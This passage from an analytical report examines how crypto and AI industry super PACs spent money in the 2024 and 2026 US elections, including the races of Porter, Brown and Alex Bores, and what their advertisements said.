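Advertising might have more effect in primaries, where party labels don't help voters choose. Kalla and Broockman thought voters were easier to persuade in primaries, according to HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes*.

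*Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections* (Bird and Peress, 2025), a newer study, gives this idea only limited support. Bird and Peress used more than 800,000 survey interviews from 2000 to 2016 to study people who saw advertisements only because their television market extended into another state with an earlier primary. In an evenly matched race between two candidates, showing everyone ten more attack advertisements raised the attacker's share by 0.4 to 4.1 points, depending on the method. Positive advertisements added 1.7 to 3.0 points. Earlier estimates for presidential general elections, converted to the same scale, range from 1.5 to 5.8 points, so advertising in primaries was about as effective as in general elections, or somewhat less so.

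Bird and Peress also found that attacks hurt only candidates who were doing well in the polls. Weaker candidates often gained support, apparently because being attacked made them look like serious contenders. But presidential primaries get heavy news coverage, and advertising may matter more in a Senate or House primary that most voters barely follow.

### Whether the money defeated Porter

California puts all Senate candidates on one primary ballot, and the two with the most votes advance, whatever their party. Porter therefore had to beat either Schiff, the leading Democrat, or Garvey, the leading Republican. Most of California's large Republican minority united behind Garvey. Schiff's campaign helped Garvey by running ads that presented him as the main rival and as too conservative for the state, which made him better known among Republicans. Schiff clearly stood to benefit from facing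 Garvey in November instead of another Democrat.

Porter also split the progressive vote with Representative Barbara Lee, who won about 10 percent. Even with all of Lee's voters, Porter would have finished about six points behind Garvey. Polls in the week before the primary showed her fighting for second place, according to the CoinDesk story, so Fairshake did not bring down a front-runner.

Porter finished about 16 points, or roughly 1.2 million votes, behind Garvey, and the size of that gap is the best evidence that Fairshake did not decide the race. To keep her out of second place, $10 million of advertising would have had to take votes from her at less than $10 each, less than one-twentieth of the cost per vote in the general elections that Sides and colleagues studied. Advertising might well be two or three times as effective in a primary, but nothing in the research suggests that it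 is twenty times as effective. The highest estimate from Bird and Peress, 4.1 points, is only about a quarter of the gap.

Fairshake's advertisements may have lost Porter some votes, but she would very probably have lost without them. Fairshake timed them well, since the effects of advertising fade within weeks and these ran right up to the vote.

### Whether the money defeated Brown

Brown lost by 3.6 points in 2024, while Donald Trump won Ohio by about 11. Brown therefore did between seven and eight points better than Kamala Harris, but he needed to do more than 11 points better to keep his seat. Few senators now outperform their party's presidential candidate by that much. Democrats also lost Senate seats in Montana and Pennsylvania that year, and neither Fairshake nor Defend American Jobs appears in the Wesleyan Media Project's data for those races. The national swing toward Republicans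 is enough to explain why Brown was in danger.

Brown might have outrun Harris by more without the crypto money, so his lead over her does not show that the money was irrelevant. The advertising record gives mixed evidence of its effect. NBC News reported in *Democrats' advertising advantage evaporates in Ohio Senate race* that Republican advertising grew sharply from mid-August and had erased the Democrats' advertising lead by September. Between September 1 and October 6, stations aired 46,383 advertisements for Moreno's side and 41,085 for Brown's, according to Wesleyan Media Project (2024). Defend American Jobs was most active in this period, but it aired its last broadcast advertisement of the cycle on October 1, five weeks before the election.

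Brown's side then recovered. Ridout, Fowler and Franz (2025) found in *Understanding the Message(s)* that it aired more ads than Moreno's over the whole period from September 1 to Election Day. They counted about 270,000 airings in the Ohio race over the full cycle. Defend American Jobs aired 33,271 in all 14 of its races, so it can't have accounted for more than about an eighth of the Ohio total. Brown lost despite his lead in advertising that autumn, which would have been larger without the crypto industry's ads.

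The figures from Sides and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the votes involved. It is an illustration of scale and not a measurement.

- Only spending from September onward should count, because summer advertisements had no effect. If the network spent its $40 million evenly between August 22 and September 30, about $30 million of it fell in September.
- The cost of $200 per vote needs adjusting for higher prices. A political advertisement cost about $650 on average in the 2016 cycle. In Ohio in the autumn of 2024 it cost about $1,100, or 1.7 times as much, which brings the cost per vote to about $340.
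- At that price, $30 million gains about 88,000 votes.
- Each voter who switches from Brown to Moreno changes the gap between them by two. The gap would therefore change by about 176,000 votes, compared with Moreno's actual lead of about 206,000.

On these assumptions, the money accounts for most, but not all, of Moreno's margin. The true effect was probably smaller, because the estimate treats every dollar as television advertising and assumes that none of the effect faded after October 1. It also assumes that the last advertisement worked as well as the first, but Sides and colleagues saw signs of diminishing returns in the most saturated races, which would include Ohio. Other Republican groups might also have spent more if the crypto industry had not.

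Adjusting for Ohio's higher advertising prices lowers the estimate too much, because part of the higher price bought a larger audience in the state's several large cities. Without the adjustment, $30 million would gain 150,000 votes, more than enough to decide the race. Promoting Moreno may also have helped, since advertising tends to do more for a little-known candidate than against a familiar one. The money could have changed the result, but it more likely added to a lead that Moreno would have had anyway.

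By the same arithmetic, the network is more likely to have decided the race in Michigan, where it supported the Democrat, Slotkin, who won by only about 19,000 votes. At Michigan's higher advertising prices, $10 million would gain about 20,000 votes and change the gap by about 40,000, if most of the advertisements ran in the autumn. Fairshake's admirers and critics seldom mention this race, perhaps because it doesn't fit the story of a punished critic or of an industry buying a Republican Senate.

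Brown's loss in Ohio became the best-known case, and people on both sides attributed it entirely to the industry's money. A labor journalist quoted by Common Dreams said Brown had lost because the industry gave $40 million to his opponent. Tim Scott, the Republican who succeeded him as chairman of the Banking Committee, thanked a crypto conference in August 2025 for "getting rid of Sherrod Brown" and said the industry had "literally" put Moreno in the Senate. Brown, preparing to run again in 2026, now described cryptocurrency as "a part of America's economy". Politicians who believed this account had reason to be careful, whether or not it was right. Even a point or two matters to a member who expects a close race.

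Fairshake also chose its targets carefully. Porter was struggling before the advertisements began, and Brown was a Democrat in a state that Trump had already won twice. Warren, the critic Fairshake named after both defeats, was also up for reelection in 2024. Her Republican opponent, John Deaton, ran on an openly pro-crypto platform, but the network largely stayed out of the race, which Warren won by nearly 20 points. White thinks the network judged her unbeatable and wanted to be seen backing winners.

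## The campaign against Alex Bores and the money on the other side

The AI network's closest equivalent to the attacks on Porter and Brown was its campaign against Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who ran for Congress in 2026. Think Big, the network's Democratic affiliate, spent about $8 million against him, and on June 23 he narrowly lost the Democratic primary to fellow assemblyman Micah Lasher. But other groups spent more than twice as much to support Bores, and Lasher wanted much the same AI rules as Bores did.

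### The first target

Bores, a former computer engineer, entered the race for New York's 12th district in October 2025. The seat, a safe Democratic one in the middle of Manhattan, was open because its longtime representative, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. On November 17, Leading the Future announced that Bores would be its first target. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025).

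They meant the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which Bores had sponsored in the State Assembly. It requires AI companies to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents, as WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) explains. The version awaiting the governor's signature that November also prohibited releasing models with unreasonable risks of critical harm and set civil penalties of up to $30 million, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. Bores had consulted OpenAI and Anthropic on his drafts. He said he dropped a requirement for outside safety audits because the industry refused it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December.

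Fairshake's main targets, a Senate committee chairman and a nationally known member of the House, had been more powerful than Bores. He was one of eight candidates in the primary, and in Congress he would have been a newcomer with little say over AI law. Molly White made this point to WYSU, and in her view the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates who might support or oppose stricter AI regulation.

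The treatment of Lasher supports her view. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, but the industry did not target him as it did Bores. Leading the Future singled out Bores, who had led the effort behind the act. If the group had only wanted to keep the act's supporters out of Congress, it would have opposed both men.

### Seven months of advertising

Think Big began advertising against Bores early. In January 2026 he sent the group a cease-and-desist letter, alleging that one of its advertisements made false statements about his past work. The group had already spent $326,000 on the advertisement and did not back down, according to City & State (2026).

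Think Big had already spent $1.1 million against Bores by February 19, when Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats who favor AI safeguards, was putting in its first $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In early March, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* put the totals at $1.95 million against Bores and about $600,000 for him.

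An early-June snapshot of Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Bores's supporters had overtaken his opponents in spending. Both sides then spent far more in the last three weeks of the race. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, Associated Press, 2026) reports $7.6 million spent against Bores by June 17 and more than $10 million spent for him by groups with some Anthropic funding. When a television debate that month broke for five commercials, three were about Bores, according to Fortune (2026).

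Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported final totals of $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. White's *Public First* page on Citation Needed attributes $13.2 million of the final total for Bores to Jobs and Democracy PAC. The table gives running totals, with "not given" where the source does not cover a group.

| Date in 2026 | Against Bores: Think Big | For Bores: Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores: other groups | Source |
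|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $1.1M | $0.45M | Not given | Bloomberg Law |
| Early March | $1.95M | $0.6M | Not given | Transformer |
| Early June | $4.2M | $3.0M | $2.5M | Transformer |
| June 17 | $7.6M | More than $10M | $3.5M pledged | Brown and colleagues |
| Final | About $8M | $13.2M | About $6M | Rogelberg; Citation Needed |

Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $3.9 million on Bores by June 9, according to its filing (Jobs and Democracy PAC, 2026). It therefore spent about $9.3 million, or 70 percent of its total, in the final two weeks.

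The table also shows why published totals for the race differ. In The Intercept, Sledge counted $21.3 million, the combined spending of Jobs and Democracy PAC and Think Big. Rogelberg's $27 million figure in Fortune includes about $6 million from supporters of Bores outside both networks. More than half of that came from You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, which spent $3.3 million, according to WYSU. Larsen co-founded Ripple, one of Fairshake's main donors, and is an investor in Anthropic. A smaller group, Dream NYC, had spent almost $600,000 by early June. The rest would have to come from its later spending or from other groups.

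Rogelberg wrote that two AI companies had spent the $27 million. That is a simplification, since Larsen belongs to neither company, OpenAI denies giving to any super PAC, and Anthropic barred the use of its donations in elections.

Outside spending on all the candidates exceeded $40 million, according to Yildirim (2026) in *AI Super PAC’s First Major Target Loses New York Congressional Primary*. That total includes $10 million for Lasher from a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg, as NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported. Lasher had once worked for Bloomberg. Lasher's allies therefore spent more to elect him than Leading the Future spent to stop Bores.

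### Who paid to defend Bores

Nobody had organized a comparable fund to protect crypto's critics from Fairshake in 2024. Democratic groups such as WinSenate spent heavily trying to reelect Brown, but they would have done so whatever he thought of crypto, so their spending gave other members no reason to expect help if they criticized the industry.

In AI, one of the leading developers, Anthropic, campaigns for stricter rules. The company and its staff gave money to the Public First network, led by former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican. They founded the network in response to Leading the Future and gave it nearly the same structure. It includes a super PAC called Public First, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. All three are tied to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action.

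On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while vast sums went to political groups that opposed AI safeguards. It wanted transparency about the most powerful models, controls on chip exports, and no federal preemption of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. On July 21, four weeks after the primary, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million and said both gifts were only for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election. The February announcement had not mentioned that limit.

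In May, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC, which could spend it on campaigns, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) pointed out. As the primary approached, four Anthropic employees and a Google DeepMind engineer gave a total of about $2.4 million between June 8 and June 11, according to Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). People at Anthropic supplied more than 90% of the $3.4 million that the super PAC raised from April to June. It passed almost all of this money on to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

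But most of the money for Bores came through Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. It gave Jobs and Democracy PAC nearly $10 million in the same three months, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That was about three quarters of the PAC's funding for the quarter. The people who paid to attack Bores were therefore easier to identify than most of those who paid to support him.

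The nonprofit Public First Action could have spent $10 million on elections without using Anthropic's gift. A week after the primary, it said it had raised more than $80 million, and a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). About $60 million therefore came from other donors, who may include people at Anthropic.

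Anthropic's $20 million probably made it easier for the nonprofit to fund advertisements for Bores, even though the gifts were restricted and Anthropic did not buy the advertisements itself. If one donor pays for education and policy work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Restricted gifts may also help it stay within the limit on campaigning by a 501(c)(4).

White describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder and notes that critics accuse the company of promoting policies that would benefit its business. Anthropic had already addressed this charge, saying that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself and that transparency requirements should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Both the charge and the reply may be true, since a company can accept a burden that it thinks is right and that would be heavier for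 its rivals.

Two Democratic organizers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched the Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC that supported Bores, in June with help from tech workers and labor unions. It presents itself as a populist movement that relies on small donations, according to *A tech worker-backed PAC is bringing a $5M knife* (2026). Thomas said people could still stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the tech sector. With that message, the group can't appeal to both parties as Public First and Fairshake have. Despite the $5 million in the headline, the group had only about $400,000 in cash at the end of June.

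Tech workers also gave to Bores directly. By early June his campaign had received $186,000 from Anthropic employees, $73,800 from Google employees and $57,500 from OpenAI employees, according to Transformer. OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the attacks on Bores.

### What Lasher and Leading the Future said

Lasher won 39 percent of the vote and Bores 35 percent. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, came third with 11 percent, followed by Nina Schwalbe with 7 percent and George Conway, a prominent critic of Trump, with 6 percent, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

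In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He had already backed the RAISE Act and also supports a moratorium on building data centers. Rogelberg wrote that Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Leading the Future gained little or nothing from his victory in terms of the votes Congress might take.

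The group's public response was muted. Vlasto said it would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In 2024, by contrast, Fairshake boasted of ending Porter's career in Congress.

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, told Axios that Leading the Future did not celebrate because "they know they were not responsible for it". Calvin advocates AI safety rules, and other explanations are possible. Boasting about an $8 million attack might have angered voters in later primaries, and it would have drawn attention to the winner's views.

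### Whether the attack worked

On one reading, the attack succeeded, because a critic who wrote an AI law lost and every other legislator could see it. Yildirim said the industry "got what they paid for". Some of the industry's opponents feared the same, and an article on Common Dreams said the strategy of defeating supporters of regulation might be working. A week before the vote, Bores said in The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026) that the outcome would show every other politician whether AI could be checked. By that test, his defeat was bad news for people who want stricter rules.

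He judged it differently on election night. In a statement that WYSU quoted, he said the donors had "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them" but had learned how ready people were to push back. He also said they had spent over $10 million, about $2 million more than the totals reporters took from federal filings.

The day before the primary, the journalist Kelsey Piper had made the fullest case for this second reading in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026). She argued that Fairshake's method worked because few voters pay attention to crypto, so a politician who criticized crypto could lose a great deal and gain almost nothing. But Americans were starting to care intensely about AI, so an attack by the AI industry could help its target. She described Leading the Future as a bet by many of the people building AI against AI's importance.

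Polls give Piper's argument some support. In a March NBC News survey, 57 percent of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. According to Rogelberg, Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other, but still ranked only 29th. Piper was right about the direction, but in mid-2026 most Americans were not yet choosing candidates based on AI. The advertising may have made the issue more important in this district than elsewhere.

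Calvin said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". His claim is difficult to check because the group announced its attack only weeks after Bores entered the race, which left little chance to measure how he would have done without it.

The March polls differ on Bores's support. Public First Action's survey had him leading Lasher by 20 percent to 19. Leading the Future's had him at 11 percent, behind Schlossberg and Conway but ahead of Lasher, who had 6. Transformer, which obtained both, noted that a third poll, for Conway's campaign, also had Bores at 11 percent. Each sponsor had reasons to publish its numbers, but Conway's pollster had no obvious stake in the dispute over AI, which makes 11 percent the more believable figure.

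Bores rose by 15 to 24 points from March to the primary, while Think Big spent about $6 million against him. The attacks did not stop his rise. But Lasher gained more, 20 to 33 points, with almost no attention from the AI groups. Voters who were undecided in March, or who left Schlossberg and Conway, moved toward both Bores and Lasher. Backlash against the industry can't explain Lasher's rise, so it may not explain all of Bores's. Lasher had the support of Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg, and he was already the clear favorite in prediction markets in March, when Leading the Future's own poll had him in fourth place.

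An Emerson College poll found the two men about level in late May. From early June, the groups supporting Bores outspent Think Big by more than three to one, and he still finished four points behind. Late attacks may have lost him some votes, and Bloomberg's money certainly helped Lasher. But far more advertising supported Bores than attacked him. If positive and negative advertisements had broadly similar effects, as Bird and Peress found in presidential primaries, AI money overall helped Bores more than it hurt him. The last few million dollars on each side probably achieved little, though, because the race was already saturated with advertising.

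Bird and Peress also found that attacks hurt front-runners but often help weaker candidates, which closely fits this case. In November 2025 Bores was an assemblyman whom most voters in the district had probably never heard of. By singling him out, the industry gave him an opponent and an issue to campaign on, and gave reporters a reason to call him. By June he was a front-runner, so attacks were more likely to hurt him. On this evidence, Leading the Future probably helped make Bores the rival Lasher then had to beat.

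Fundraising gives stronger evidence of a backlash than the polls do. Bores almost immediately used the November announcement to seek donations from people who "don't want Trump mega-donors writing all tech policy", according to Newsio (2025). Jobs and Democracy PAC entered the race only after Think Big had spent $1.1 million, and it ultimately spent eight times as much on Bores as on any other candidate. It might have supported the sponsor of the RAISE Act anyway, but hardly on that scale. His defeat did not deter its donors. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which included the week after the primary, and its organizers credited anger at the industry's super PACs.

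Fairshake avoided much of this by waiting until the last weeks before Porter's primary, when it was too late for anyone to organize a defense. Leading the Future announced its target seven months ahead. An early announcement gives other legislators more time to take note, but it also gives the other side time to raise money.

### The lesson for other politicians

Lasher's victory matters mainly for its effect on the next legislator who considers writing an AI bill. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was signaling to politicians that it would target anyone who pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, while Public First was signaling that it would support them. Neither network got the result it wanted. Public First had hoped to claim that it had elected a champion of regulation.

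When Brad Carson announced the $80 million, he said Public First would not let any official who backed AI safeguards "stand alone". The network's spending on Bores makes that promise believable, but it would be hard to keep in many races because this one took more than half of the network's recorded spending. A defending network also has to respond wherever its opponents choose to attack, and whenever they do.

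Piper's contrast between crypto's success and AI's failure is also too sharp. She cited Porter's defeat as evidence that Fairshake's method worked, but Porter would very probably have lost anyway. Bores, too, may have lost for reasons that had little to do with AI money. The two defeats affected the super PACs' reputations differently. Fairshake claimed credit for Porter's defeat, and many politicians believed it. Leading the Future could not easily claim credit for Bores's, because its opponents had outspent it and the seat had gone to another sponsor of the law it disliked.

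Some legislators may conclude from the race that voting for an AI bill is safer than being its lead sponsor. Lasher supported the RAISE Act, faced no attacks and won. If enough politicians who want AI rules follow his example, Leading the Future will have made it harder to find lead sponsors for AI bills, even where it has not changed any votes.

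## Advertisements about other subjects

The crypto network's advertisements in 2024 rarely mentioned crypto, and most of the AI networks' advertisements in 2026 did not mention AI. They were about immigration, drug prices, Social Security, corruption and Donald Trump. A group that buys such an advertisement wants a particular candidate to win or lose, so it chooses the subject most likely to move voters in that district, and politicians can still find out who paid.

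### Why the groups leave their industry out

In Axios' *No crypto talk in the election ads crypto paid for* (2024), Matthew Erickson, a partner at the political messaging firm 76Words, called advertising on other subjects a "banal fact" of political communication. He said an industry that enters an election wants its allies to win and does not need to persuade voters of its legislative goals. In Axios' *Crypto industry quietly powers negative campaign ads in Illinois* (2026), the law professor Michael Kang likewise said that people with money want certain political outcomes and will "run ads on whatever they need to" to get them.

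Crypto is also a poor subject for an advertisement. Molly White told DL News that campaigners know voters don't care about it and that "a lot of people are actually turned off by crypto". She said voters who heard that their representative was going to fight for crypto would wonder why the representative wasn't spending that time on local problems.

More voters have opinions about AI, but many are hostile to it. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. Batycka's *Fairshake defends midterm spending as voter trust crashes* cites another 2026 poll, which found that most Americans distrust both crypto and AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) linked this skepticism to the fact that most of the AI super PACs' advertisements in Texas do not mention AI.

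Most voters don't notice who pays for an advertisement, but Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Tribune that candidates typically notice who spends on their behalf. He said officeholders will probably listen to the industry because they expect it to spend again, and "may be afraid of making them angry". Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the AI groups are mostly electing people who already agree with them. If he is right, the groups have even less reason to mention AI in their advertisements, because the candidates need votes and don't need to be persuaded.

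Some of those candidates state their agreement publicly. Jessica Steinmann, a Republican who won a House primary in Texas with the help of about $511,000 from American Mission, has sections on AI and crypto on her website. She promises to cut regulations so the United States stays ahead of China in AI. American Mission's television advertisement for her mentioned law enforcement, the cost of living and a promise to "promote and advance American innovation".

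### What the crypto advertisements were about

Axios reviewed 59 advertisements that Fairshake and its two affiliates ran between September 1 and October 24, 2024. None mentioned cryptocurrency or blockchain, the technology behind it.

Many of the advertisements credited a candidate on a subject that voters usually associate with the other party. Protect Progress promoted Elissa Slotkin, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, as someone who would secure the border. Fairshake praised Representative Don Davis, a North Carolina Democrat, for bringing in border patrol agents and rural internet, and the Colorado Democrat Yadira Caraveo for bipartisanship and fighting crime. Advertisements for the Republican Bernie Moreno in Ohio promised to protect Social Security, and two for Representative Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, were about family and child care. Axios' *A crypto PAC is one of Minnesota's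 biggest election spenders* (2024) reported that advertisements there called the Democrat Angie Craig a "bipartisan champion" who had worked to lower the cost of insulin. This approach makes sense in a general election, where undecided voters might choose either party.

The attacks were mostly about ethics. In its $10 million campaign against Katie Porter, Fairshake accused her of taking corporate money, and it told CoinDesk that her own super PAC was misleading Californians about her record. The *Sacramento Bee* rated the accusation "mostly false", according to a press release from Porter's campaign. Her campaign said she had never accepted money from corporate PACs and refused contributions from executives in the banking, drug and oil industries. DL News found that the advertisements attacking Porter and Jamaal Bowman left out their statements about crypto.

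In Illinois in 2026, Fairshake ran advertisements about subjects other than crypto. One linked Juliana Stratton, a Democratic candidate for the U.S. Senate, to Michael Madigan, the former Illinois House speaker convicted of corruption. Another brought up a 2014 tax case involving La Shawn Ford, who was running for the U.S. House. The industry's interest in Ford probably had less to do with the tax case than with his 2025 vote in the state legislature for consumer protections on crypto.

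Stratton's campaign said Fairshake had reserved more than $7 million of advertising against her. The campaign accused her rival Raja Krishnamoorthi of benefiting from a "MAGA super PAC", although Fairshake was not formally backing him. Candidates can draw attention to who paid for an advertisement against them even when it doesn't mention the group's industry.

In Florida's 24th district, where Representative Frederica Wilson was not running again, crypto super PACs spent $2,056,911 against the Democrat Oliver Gilbert, according to Citation Needed. They spent nothing to support his primary opponents. Spending only on attacks helps an unpopular industry because no candidate has to defend accepting its help, though Krishnamoorthi's experience suggests this protection is limited.

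### What Bellingcat found in the AI advertisements

Koltai found that the AI groups' advertisements often did not mention AI. She analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates in the midterms. Her examples come from Google's Ads Transparency Center, a public archive of advertising on Google's services, and from searches for political videos shown in the United States between January 1 and October 23, 2026.

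The archive is useful for comparing what one group tells different audiences, but it doesn't cover broadcast television or mail. It also lists different cuts of the same advertisement separately, as Citation Needed points out in its notes on crypto advertising, so a few hundred entries may represent far fewer distinct messages. The Texas Tribune's reporting, which draws on television data, supports the same general conclusion.

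Loyalty or opposition to Trump was a prominent theme, as in Leading the Future's contrasting advertisements for Ben McAdams in Utah and Chris Gober in Texas. American Mission spent about $372,000 before Gober's primary to air an advertisement calling him a "MAGA warrior" and a "Trump conservative" who "knows how to win a fight". Its closest reference to AI was a mention of his support for investing in technology in Texas to "defeat China".

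The two advertisements contradict each other if read as statements of what Leading the Future believes, but they are consistent as ways of electing two people who might vote the same way on AI. Each appeared under a different affiliate's name, so few voters were likely to connect them.

The Public First network, which wants stricter AI rules, also ran advertisements about other subjects. Its Republican affiliate, Defending Our Values PAC, spent almost $480,000 on Carlos De La Cruz before his primary in Texas. Its Democratic affiliate, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent close to $150,000 on Colin Allred, a former congressman running to return to the House from Dallas. Koltai found that the network's advertisements appeared to support or criticize Trump depending on the audience. The ones she shows for De La Cruz and Allred do not mention AI.

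Allred himself was happy to discuss AI. His website had a chatbot, presented as his six-month-old puppy, that offered to explain his plans for AI. They included a federal framework that would leave state laws in place, one of Public First's main aims.

Both networks may have avoided AI in their advertisements because it still ranked well below other issues for most voters in 2026. That would have given them reason to discuss other subjects, whichever side of the AI debate was more popular. Fear of an unpopular subject can't explain Public First's choice, since the public distrusts AI and the network was supporting candidates who wanted safeguards. ArcaMax joked in an article on the AI super PACs that one advertisement was so generic it almost seemed to be written by AI. The advertisement said Val Hoyle, a Democratic representative from Oregon, was "standing up to big pharma" and "fighting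 for local jobs".

The AI groups' advertisements were more partisan than the crypto advertisements Axios had reviewed two years earlier. Timing probably explains most of the difference. Axios looked at the last two months of a general election, while the two AI networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to Sludge. Primary voters are more likely to reward a "MAGA warrior" than a "bipartisan champion".

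### The advertisements for and against Bores

The campaign against Alex Bores, who narrowly lost his primary in June 2026, began with an argument about AI. An early advertisement warned that laws like his RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). This was Leading the Future's real objection to him, and its leaders used nearly the same words with reporters.

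Think Big's second advertisement was about immigration. According to City & State, it accused Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars at the software company Palantir from "building and selling the tech for ICE" and "powering their deportations". ICE is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations. Bores answered the advertisement with a cease-and-desist letter. His years at Palantir were a fair subject for a Democratic primary, but Think Big was an odd group to raise them, because Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, was among Leading the Future's backers, and American Mission was promoting Trump's supporters in other states.

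By June, Think Big was telling viewers that corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores, according to Fortune. Anthropic employees had given money to his campaign. But nearly all the money behind the attack came from an investment firm and OpenAI's president, and viewers who knew that might have taken it less seriously. Fairshake, which is funded by companies, had attacked Porter in the same way.

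The change of subject suggests that the network did not expect its case against state AI laws to persuade many Manhattan Democrats. AI was a more useful subject for Bores's supporters, because his opponents had already made it the main story of his campaign. One advertisement supporting him featured a robotic voice that introduced itself as an AI super PAC.

### Who made the case for AI openly

Leading the Future left most of the open argument about AI to its nonprofit, Build American AI. In October 2025, a person familiar with the plans told Axios that the nonprofit would spend at least $10 million on advertising by spring 2026. The planned amount was more than Think Big eventually spent against Bores. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto said they would "highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities" and challenge what they called misinformation from ideological groups.

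This division of work makes the funding harder to trace, because the advertisements that discuss AI come from the part of the network that generally does not have to name its donors.

The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, accused the network of also placing advertisements with social media influencers without disclosing the funding. Some of this content was labeled "left-leaning female lifestyle and family". The group said a Republican operative answered the request for comment about it.

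### Whether the advertisements mislead voters

Critics usually complain that voters can't tell whose interests an advertisement serves. Erickson, who had called the practice ordinary, agreed that this was "very challenging" for voters. Fairshake declined to comment on the 2024 review and did not respond to Axios about its Illinois advertisements in 2026, so Erickson's explanation has to serve as the defense. It is reasonable for much of the positive advertising. If Angie Craig did work to lower the price of insulin, a voter who supports her for that reason has learned something true, whatever the advertiser wanted.

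The defense is weaker for attacks on a candidate's integrity, because how much a voter should believe them depends partly on their source. It doesn't cover false statements, and the Bee's verdict on the Porter advertisement is a more serious criticism than the fact that the advertisement didn't mention crypto.

Federal disclosure law only partly addresses the problem. Each of Fairshake's Illinois advertisements ended with a statement that Fairshake was responsible for the content, but voters cannot tell from that name, or from names such as American Mission and Jobs and Democracy PAC, which industry is behind the group.

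Committees report independent expenditures to the FEC on a form with fields for the recipient of the money, the amount, the dates, the purpose, and whether the spending supports or opposes the candidate. In July 2026, for example, another committee active in Gilbert's race reported $33,750 for a "Digital Advertising Buy". The form does not show the content of the advertisement, so researchers have to find the advertisements themselves. Citation Needed collects crypto advertisements mostly by hand and asks readers to send in any that are missing.

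Both industries could have hidden more. The Intercept (2026) contrasts their permanent party affiliates with the "pop-up" super PACs associated with AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. A committee that appears a few weeks before a primary may not have to name its donors until after the vote, but Fairshake and Leading the Future had been filing reports for months.

Such reports show less about the Public First network, because much of its money came through its nonprofit, Public First Action. By Koltai's count, the nonprofit gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC. Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules that would make such money easier to trace.

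## Backing likely winners and the 2026 results

White (2026) recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake claimed its side had won 91 percent of its races in 2024 and cited this as proof that "the voters last year were clear". After the November 2026 midterms, Fairshake put its win rate at about 92 percent. Both figures may well be accurate, but they count a $150,000 race the same as a $64 million one. About half of what the Fairshake network spent in 2026 went to the losing side, and its most expensive campaign failed to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. The AI network had few losses, largely because it took few risks after the primaries.

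### How small sums raise a win rate

Suppose a super PAC enters ten close races and its side wins five, a win rate of 50 percent. If it also buys a little advertising for 40 candidates in safe seats, and all of them win as expected, its win rate rises to 90 percent (45 of 50 races), even though the extra advertising changed no results.

White calls this a "back the winners" strategy. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) illustrates it with the 39 candidates endorsed in 2024 by Stand With Crypto, the scorecard group that Coinbase founded. About 32 of them had at least a 75 percent chance of winning, and 27 had at least a 90 percent chance. If those odds were accurate, at least 28 of the 32 would on average have won without any help. But Stand With Crypto is separate from Fairshake, and an endorsement costs nothing, so the example is better evidence of the industry's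 habits than of how Fairshake spent its money.

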